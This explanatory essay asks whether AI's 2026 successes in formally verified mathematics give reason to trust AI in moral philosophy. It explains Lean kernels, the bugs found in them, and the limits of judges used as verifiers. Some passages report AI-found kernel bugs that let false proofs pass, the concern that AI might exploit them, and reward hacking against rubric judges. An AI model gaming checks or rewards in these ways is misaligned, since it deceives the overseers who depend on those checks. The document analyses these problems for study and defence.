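# What AI-assisted mathematics shows about using AI in moral philosophy

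## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and how a moral argument differs

Moral philosophers study what people ought to do and why, and they work by argument, as mathematicians do. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over much of this work in mathematics and solved many problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians could accept some of the proofs before anyone had read them because software called a proof assistant had checked them. People or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks every step. Moral philosophy has no counterpart in general use, and whether it could have one depends on what a proof assistant certifies.

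### What a formal proof is

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert gave a definition of proof exact enough for a machine to apply. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version in which a proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, ending with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom, meaning one of a fixed set of starting assumptions, or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The second option is a rule of inference called modus ponens.

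Checking such a list takes patience but no understanding of the theorem. The checker goes through the lines in order and confirms that each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines. Finding the list is harder, because at every point there are infinitely many correct next lines, and almost all of them are no help in reaching the theorem. So mathematicians can spend a century looking for a proof that a computer can check mechanically once they find it.

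Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way. Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to publish an article in Hilbert's system. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede write that ordinary published proofs are often full of gaps and unstated assumptions, rely on what the community already understands, and quite often contain small mistakes. Turning one into a formal proof used to be very slow. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and runs to some 500,000 lines.

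### What Lean does with one

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off from Lean's core library in 2017. Hales reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone writing a new proof can cite a theorem in the library instead of proving it again. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn, but only selected research topics.

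Here is a short Lean theorem, adapted from the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. It expresses the familiar rule that if one statement implies another and the second is false, then the first is false too.

```
theorem backwards (p q : Prop) (hpq : p → q) (hnq : ¬q) : ¬p :=
  fun hp : p => hnq (hpq hp)
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. The bracket `(p q : Prop)` introduces p and q as any two propositions. The next two brackets name the assumptions that p implies q (`hpq`) and that q is false (`hnq`). The claim, that p is false, comes after the colon that follows the brackets.

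The second line is the proof. Lean defines "not p" as "p implies a contradiction", so the proof has to derive a contradiction from p. It first assumes p and names this assumption `hp`. Applying `hpq` to `hp` gives q, and applying `hnq` to that result gives the contradiction.

In Lean, every proof has a type, which is the proposition it proves. The assumption `hpq` works like a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q. To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of the expression on the second line and compares it with the claim on the first. If someone left out a step and wrote `hnq hp`, Lean would reject the line, because `hnq` takes a proof of q and `hp` is a proof of p. Long proofs require many more of these comparisons, and subtler ones, but the computer never has to judge whether the reasoning is convincing.

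Lean accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel, a small program that, according to Lean's reference manual, does nothing except check proofs. Larger programs called tactics help people find proofs. Tactics may contain mistakes, but these do little harm because the kernel still checks whatever a tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4* attributes the general principle to Adam Chlipala's account of the "de Bruijn criterion": to believe a proof, one can ignore how it was found and rely on the checker alone. Lean therefore suits AI well, since the kernel applies the same test to a student's proof as to one from a language model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

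The kernel is also software, and in 2026 AI agents turned out to be very good at finding bugs in it. In response, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, so that users can check one proof with several different programs (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in that proof is consistent. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Breitner, who supervised Claude in writing con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

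Formal proofs would matter little outside a small community if people still had to write them by hand. With autoformalization, an AI system reads an ordinary mathematical paper and produces the formal version. By Hales's account, the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in whenever its system got stuck on the prime number theorem in September 2025. A year later Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had generated in 11 days. Taylor distinguishes autoformalization from what he calls semi-autoformalization, in which a person guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. The person stays involved because the kernel cannot check everything.

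### What the kernel leaves to people

A proof assistant cannot check the axioms a proof starts from. Lean lets users add any axiom, and its developers warn in the manual's chapter on axioms that Lean cannot tell whether a new one is consistent with the rest. In their example, a user declares a contradiction to be true and then proves that 2 = 5. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because everything follows from a contradiction. Lean also has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can at least see what the author assumed.

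For most of mathematics the list of axioms is short. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, they are that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any collection known not to be empty, and that related objects become equal when one groups them into classes. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refines earlier work showing that the system as a whole is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent when one adds the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of extremely large infinite number. That assumption is substantial, but it is public and is the same for theorem after theorem, so a mathematician who rejected one result in Mathlib because of it would have to suspect a great many others.

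The kernel also cannot check that the formal statement is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but a different mistake might produce one that is true, easy to prove and of no interest. Lean's developers write in their guide to validating proofs that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

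### How a moral argument is built

Logicians have an old pair of terms for what a proof assistant does and does not certify. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Take an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; therefore she owns a Saturn. The argument is valid, and one can see this without knowing who Elizabeth is. If she actually drives a Toyota and owns no other car, it is valid and unsound, and no amount of staring at the argument will reveal the fault. Someone has to go and look in the garage. (An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so exposing a false premise does not settle the matter the other way.)

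Moral arguments have the same structure. Some of their premises state general moral principles, and others state judgements about particular cases, often invented ones. Utilitarianism, for instance, is the principle that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A well-known argument against it concerns a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man and having him hanged. According to the argument, if utilitarianism is true, the sheriff ought to frame the man; it is not true that he ought to; so utilitarianism is false.

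That is the Lean theorem above, with "utilitarianism is true" for p and "the sheriff ought to frame the man" for q. If someone entered the two premises as assumptions, the kernel would accept the conclusion. But a convinced utilitarian can start from the same conditional premise, add that utilitarianism is true, and conclude that the sheriff ought to frame the man. Philosophers call this biting the bullet. The Lean proof is even shorter, just `hpq hp`, and the kernel would accept it too. Both arguments are valid, and at most one is sound. Deciding which depends on whether the judgement about the sheriff deserves more trust than the principle. No check like looking in the garage can settle that, or at least philosophers do not agree on what the check would be.

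Mathematics also rests on unproved assumptions, but mathematicians agree on most of them before they start, and their effort then goes into the many steps from those assumptions to the theorem. The sheriff argument has only one step, and people disagree about its premises, so a machine that certified the step would save very little labour. A checker might do more for longer moral arguments, but someone would still have to translate words such as "harm" or "ought" into a formal language without changing their meaning, which is a harder form of Buzzard's problem with Fermat.

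Moral philosophers have a method for deciding which premise to give up. The political philosopher John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* it is the dominant method in the field. A person starts from considered judgements, those made when well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome, and looks for general principles that fit and explain them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the person revises one of them, and continues until they agree. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any judgement can be revised; Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". So one person may reject utilitarianism because of the sheriff's case,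 while another who finds the principle compelling enough may change their verdict on the sheriff. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, presents a formal model of the process, but in practice people rely on reflection and debate, and two careful people may reach different conclusions.

### Training on checkable answers

Proof checkers are also useful earlier, when developers train AI models. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, test each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make the attempts that passed more likely. This training on checkable answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and no person needs to grade the attempts. For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the test may be a program that extracts the final number and compares it with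 the known one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method simple but brittle, because a model may solve the problem but lose the reward by formatting the answer oddly.

A proof assistant can check the whole of a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained to find proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, by practising on millions of problems that had been automatically translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and together with a separate geometry system it reached a silver medallist's score.

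Even where the method works, a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no signal to learn from, and passing a check measures only a narrow kind of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that developers still need rewards based on human raters' preferences for subjective tasks and for tasks where a good answer depends on context. Moral questions seem to be tasks of this kind, and a model trained on raters' preferences about them may learn the raters' mistakes.

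### The question and four answers

Writers have moved towards four positions on whether AI's success in mathematics gives people reason to entrust moral philosophy to AI, and whether anything could do in moral philosophy what the proof checker does in mathematics.

- Moral philosophy lacks what made the delegation safe: its answers are, in the words of Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, "generally unverifiable", and so people cannot tell good AI work from bad as they can in mathematics.
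- Part of moral philosophy can be machine-checked, namely the part that concerns what follows from what, even if the premises remain in dispute.
- Good judgement can be carried over from checkable subjects, so that an AI system whose ways of reasoning do best where people can test the answers would deserve some trust where they cannot; Bentham's Bulldog, for all the difficulty about verification, leans this way.
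- Delegated answers miss the point of moral philosophy, because the point is for people to understand the reasons themselves, much as De Toffoli and Duede hold that a mathematical proof should give human beings insight.

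## What AI achieved in mathematics, and what people still had to check

In 2026 AI systems translated long-accepted proofs into Lean and settled conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades. The translated theorems were already known to be true, so translating them mainly tested the tools. But mathematicians had to decide how much to trust a computer's check of the new results, since nobody knew beforehand whether they were true.

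### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and number theorists have long accepted it. The formal proof that Anthropic announced on 4 September 2026 follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of his argument. Kevin Buzzard tested the formal proof for the company. He had a personal interest because he had received a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem.

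Buzzard describes the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *FLT* (2026), on his Xena Project blog. The code had more than 13.4 million lines and passed every check. On a machine with 96 processor cores, it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib. The argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but other mathematicians had already formalized the proof for the smaller ones.

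Buzzard thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, because he had already been 99.9 per cent sure of the proof. But the result showed how fast AI could now formalize proofs. In 11 days, the AI system wrote more than 25 times as many lines as there are in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which had taken people about two decades.

That ratio somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because AI systems write long-winded Lean. Hales reports that the company Math Inc.'s first formalization of a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions had about 500,000 lines, which pruning cut to about 200,000. Even with a generous allowance for padding, the difference is still between years and days. But a short time doesn't mean a low price, and Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

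### New results from May to November

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this "unit distance conjecture" in May 2026, while the company was evaluating the model. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof in the traditional way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026).

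Mathematicians could not keep having nine experts read each result. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), with results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. In September it announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. That proof came with a Lean version.

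On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues part of the release. One paper it lists proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Another shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the figures four days later. By OpenAI's count, the papers solve 63 per cent of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, cost between $100 and $1,000.

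Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. A reader can often check a counterexample by testing a single object, but has to check every step of a general proof because any of them may be wrong.

One of the October papers proved a result close to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where its value is zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Some of the zeros are easy to find and are called trivial. The others all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side, in a 199-page paper.

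Six weeks later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the whole hypothesis. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which Breitner describes as written by AI.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the preceding six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year before that was four.

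### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

On 12 November, between OpenAI's release and Alpöge's, Buzzard published the blog post from which the earlier example of the misstated Fermat theorem comes. The post sets out four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked an AI-written proof:

1. Does the formal statement say what the mathematician meant?
2. Does the code compile?
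3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three, given good enough software. The first needs a reader who knows the mathematics.

The statement in the Fermat example is two lines long, so anyone who knows both Lean and number theory will easily spot the mistake. OpenAI's release had a less subtle problem on a larger scale. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in around 38 of them (about 13 per cent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

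One of these, Paper 194, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls the formalized corollary an impressive achievement already. But someone who saw the paper and the Lean file side by side could easily believe that Lean's kernel had verified the conjecture, though OpenAI never claimed this. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were finished.

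(Counts of the Lean code disagree. Buzzard's post also gives the share of papers that have some as "around 45%", although 290 is only 40 per cent of 722. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, promised more formal versions as the company obtained them, so the counts may reflect different days as well as different definitions.)

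Harder cases arise when a theorem is about objects that Mathlib does not yet define. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Most of these blocks belong to infinite families, but 26 "sporadic" ones do not. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the classification in Lean.

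Its formal statement is only a few lines long, but it depends on definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard estimated that about 5,600 of them affect the theorem's meaning, because they define things like the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

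Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof does rule out some mistakes. If the library had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out mistakes that leave the theorem true. If a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification but still true and provable.

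Some conjectures take a lot of code just to state in Lean. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of open problems written in Lean, and in November someone proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The proposed statement needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so there isn't even the kind of indirect evidence that Axiom's proof provides.

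### Whether the code compiles and proves that statement

Compiling a Lean project means having Lean read and check every file. This takes seconds for a student's exercise, but when Buzzard tried it with the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can run programs and an AI-written one might in theory delete everything on the disk.

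Lean's official guide to validating proofs supports this precaution. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are meant to mislead the user, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is reasonable even if AI systems don't intend to cheat, because a system that has learned to get proofs past Lean may find a trick that a person would never try. A check strong enough to stop deliberate cheating will also stop such tricks.

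Lean code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a proof, Lean accepts the claim for the time being and issues a warning. An author can also assume the hard part of a proof as an axiom, or redefine a familiar symbol in another file. In a project with thousands of files, a reader may never find where the author did this.

Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator for this. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using only trusted definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The program then checks that the long project proves exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. People have to read the challenge, but not the millions of other lines.

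### The kernel bugs of 2026

Everything so far assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026 it accepted one that was not.

The false proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction.

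de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had happened. Lean users can define new types of object, and a definition can refer to the new type inside another type, as when someone defines a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If a parameter of the original played no part in the objects themselves, it disappeared from the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. An author could put an expression of the wrong type there, and from that derive a contradiction.

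Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. More worryingly, a second program had also accepted the false proof. This was nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language so that it would not share the kernel's mistakes. It did not share this one, but the version that checked Kumar's file was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had since fixed. That version let through the expression that the kernel had failed to inspect.

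Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. A further search gives his explanation some support. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught.

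These bugs cast little doubt on proofs people had already written, because reaching one meant bypassing the normal route into Lean and sending a definition straight to the kernel, which nobody does by accident. The worry was that future AI systems might exploit a bug when that was easier than proving a hard theorem. When Breitner wrote about this in December, he had not seen an AI agent try it without being asked.

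He set out to remove the possibility anyway. On 30 July he described to Claude a checker that would justify each of its steps in ordinary set theory as it ran, so that every proof it accepted would come with its own guarantee. After some weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. The next checker, Con-leche, avoids this slowdown because its guarantee covers the program itself, so it doesn't have to produce a new one for each proof.

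De Moura lists some remaining gaps. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the new guarantee depends partly on the old software. Another program, the compiler, also has to translate con-leche into machine instructions before a computer can run it, and a bug there could undermine the guarantee. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two compilers would probably need matching bugs for both checkers to accept the same false proof.

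### How mathematicians certified the Riemann proof in a day

Alpöge published his library eight days after Buzzard's four questions appeared. Mathematicians had dealt with the first question long before, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the definition, which is only a couple of lines long. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is one half, which puts s on the centre line. The definition writes the trivial zeros as `-2 * (n + 1)` rather than `-2 * n` because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, the same detail that spoiled the two-line Fermat. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there,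 but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined this definition, and the definition of the zeta function behind it, when they had no particular proof to defend or attack. So nobody had to trust Alpöge or the AI about what the theorem meant.

The remaining questions were work for computers, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT put them to work the same day, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to run the checks. By 22:05 UTC he had these results:

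| Check | Result | What could otherwise have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files of the project | Passed at 16:43 | Files missing or broken |
| List the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones | A hidden assumption or a `sorry` |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical | Someone had altered a definition |
| Check the full proof with nanoda | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes | A bug in the official kernel |
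| Check the full proof with con-leche | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes | A programming mistake in a checker |
| Compare the theorem with the challenge file | Match | A proof of some other statement |

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the newest release of Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions, so they gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. The official kernel was still checking the exported proof late that evening.

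At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib published a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It answers yes to each of Buzzard's questions and declares "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the library on their own machines and obtained the same exported file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted that file, and two separate programs had confirmed that the theorem was the one in Mathlib. All the checkers worked on an inert export, so any harmful code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

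The number of people and programs checking a proof matters more than any one check. Sutherland had help from an AI system, so his report alone would have left doubt about whether that system had worked correctly. But anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory could download the exported proof and rerun the checks.

### The papers without Lean code

More than half of OpenAI's papers had no formal version, so mathematicians had to check them by reading. OpenAI warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper. Two others relied on a construction from that paper, and OpenAI withdrew all three. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call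 normal for research at this level.

Only three of some 430 papers had been withdrawn, which may overstate how reliable they are, because withdrawals reflect only the mistakes people had found so far. Few mathematicians can fully understand any one of these papers, and those who can had hundreds of others to choose from.

A kernel always catches a sign error. The wrong sign makes the expression prove a different statement from the one the next step needs, so Lean stops there. Lean would also have stopped at the two dependent papers, because a Lean proof can use a result only if someone has proved it or openly assumed it, whereas an ordinary paper can just cite it. In another of the October papers, OpenAI's model settles whether an algorithm could decide which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two more new results from the same release, and nobody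 had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote.

### The work that remained

When a theorem has a formal proof, people can know it is true without following the argument. The nine mathematicians who verified the unit distance disproof had to be skilled enough to find any gap in it. Nobody needed that skill to certify the Riemann proof, which was probably far too long for anyone to read.

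How much people still have to check depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. For Riemann, they relied on a definition that experts had already examined, and they did not have to read the 17 million lines of proof. For the finite simple groups they have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and for the Hodge conjecture over 10,000. Riemann required little checking because hundreds of contributors had spent years building Mathlib, a library that other mathematicians trust. Libraries that AI systems write may increase the work again, because someone must read each new definition before anyone can rely on a theorem that uses it. Tau Ceti already has over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion.

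People also have to maintain the checkers, and most mathematicians have to trust those who do. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he has not convinced himself of them by studying the proofs. But any mathematician who doubts a certificate can run another checker or write one, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

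Reading definitions has no such safeguard, because no program can compare a formal statement with what a mathematician had in mind. But mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a definition is wrong. Someone who suspects an error in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem can set a, b and c to zero, and everyone who checks the arithmetic will agree that the statement needs repair.

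## The view that moral philosophy lacks what made the delegation safe

People who take the first of the four positions think moral philosophers cannot settle their disagreements as mathematicians can, and so cannot hand their work to AI on the same terms. The proof checker did three jobs. It supplied a reward when developers trained the models, picked out the few good proofs from many attempts, and gave people not involved in the work a reason to believe the result. A substitute might do one of these jobs in ethics and fail at the others.

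### Supplying a reward for training

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference of mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. It says AI developers are interested in mathematics because of this first job, since automatic checking gives them almost unlimited feedback for training.

To get the same benefit in ethics, developers would need a judge with the three properties that *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out. Its verdicts must track the truth, getting a verdict must take much less work than producing an answer, and a model trained to get its approval must not be able to get it for false claims. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that only formal subjects currently have such judges, and that with enough training a model can get false claims past both human raters and AI judges.

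An imperfect judge can still be useful, depending on what kind of mistakes it makes. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and tested the effect of deliberately flawed rewards. The model solved about 18 per cent of the test problems before training and 44 per cent after training with an accurate reward. When Hou reversed 10 per cent of the verdicts at random, two training runs still reached 42 and 46 per cent. But when the reward depended only on the answer's format, the runs reached 26 and 23 per cent, although the model got the format right 97 per cent of the time.

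Random mistakes do little harm because they average out. If a judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, the average reward is 1 − ε for a right answer and ε for a wrong one, so right answers are still rewarded more as long as ε is below one half. The model learns a consistent mistake because it doesn't average out. Hou tested only one small model, but this part of the explanation doesn't depend on the model's size.

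People who judge moral arguments probably make many of the same mistakes. Raters from a slave-owning society would have rewarded arguments for slavery, and hiring more of them would not have corrected the error.

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests training with rubrics in medicine and science, using a panel of three leading AI models to check the judge that supplied the reward. With weak judges, the trained model's scores rose much more than the panel's grading justified. The model had learned, for instance, to satisfy half of a two-part criterion and get credit for both. Stronger judges reduced the problem, but they still favored the trained model when they used the rubric, while judges without the rubric favored the original. A rubric for moral arguments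 would have to list what makes a moral argument good, and philosophers disagree about much of that list.

### Filtering many candidates

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate arguments on some question and exactly one is right. A careful judge accepts right arguments 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. On average, the judge accepts 0.9 right arguments and 99.9 wrong ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the accepted arguments are right.

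Now replace the judge with a checker that accepts every right argument and only one wrong argument in a million. It passes the right one and, on average, 0.001 wrong ones, so about 99.9 per cent of what it accepts is right. In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts right ones at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, then

share right among those accepted = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

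When p is tiny, the share of accepted arguments that are right depends almost entirely on f. Even if the judge in the example accepted every right argument, only 1 per cent of the accepted arguments would be right.

Mathematicians run into the same problem when they use a weaker check than a kernel. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had models attempt mathematics problems several times and asked human experts to re-examine solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found errors in 28 per cent of the accepted solutions to problems that needed two attempts, and in 49 per cent for problems that needed five to eight. Models produce fewer right answers to harder problems, so a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that making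 more attempts doesn't change the chance of accepting a wrong answer, which limits accuracy however much computing one uses.

An obvious remedy is to require several judges to agree, which works very well if their mistakes are independent. But suppose 10 of the 999 wrong arguments are persuasive enough to fool every judge, while each judge still accepts 10 per cent of the wrong arguments overall.

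| Judges who must all accept | Share right, independent mistakes | Share right, ten arguments fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 42% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 98% | 5.6% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 3.4% |

In the last column, extra judges soon make things worse, because the ten persuasive arguments always get through and each new judge might reject the right one. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general theory of such shared blind spots and recommends finding judges who differ from one another rather than adding more of the same. That may be difficult with AI judges. Han cites a finding that nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Majority voting doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if most wrong answers fool most judges,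 a larger panel accepts more of them.

All these figures rest on assumptions. The starting rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The calculation also treats a judge's error rates as fixed, but a model trained to please the judge would raise the 10 per cent rate. The checker's rate of one in a million is plausible only if people have already made sure that the formal statement is the intended one.

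### What "right" would mean

The calculation also assumes that every candidate is either right or wrong. In mathematics a candidate is right if it proves the formal statement. (It may still be worthless. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) shows that even a perfect proof checker gives no help in telling valuable theorems from trivial ones.)

Calling a moral argument "right" could mean that it is valid, but the arguments for and against framing the innocent man are both valid. It could mean that the argument is sound, but then the judge has to know which premises are true. Or it could mean that the argument is good by professional standards. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that analytic philosophers often agree on which arguments are new or which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the answers. A filter based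 on these standards seems feasible, but it would let through strong arguments for opposite conclusions.

Some philosophers think there are no moral facts independent of what people would accept on reflection. On that view, an argument might be right for one person and wrong for another, and the judge's error rates would depend on whose reflection counts.

Even if there are moral facts, nobody can measure how often a moral judge gets them wrong. Rao and colleagues could estimate their verifier's error rate because experts could recheck the solutions and find the mistakes. Only other moral judges could re-examine a moral judge's verdicts, and they may share the same blind spots. So nobody could support an estimate as precise as "under 1 per cent" in ethics. Someone who used a moral judge to filter arguments would not know whether 1 per cent or 60 per cent of the accepted ones were right.

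### Giving outsiders grounds for trust

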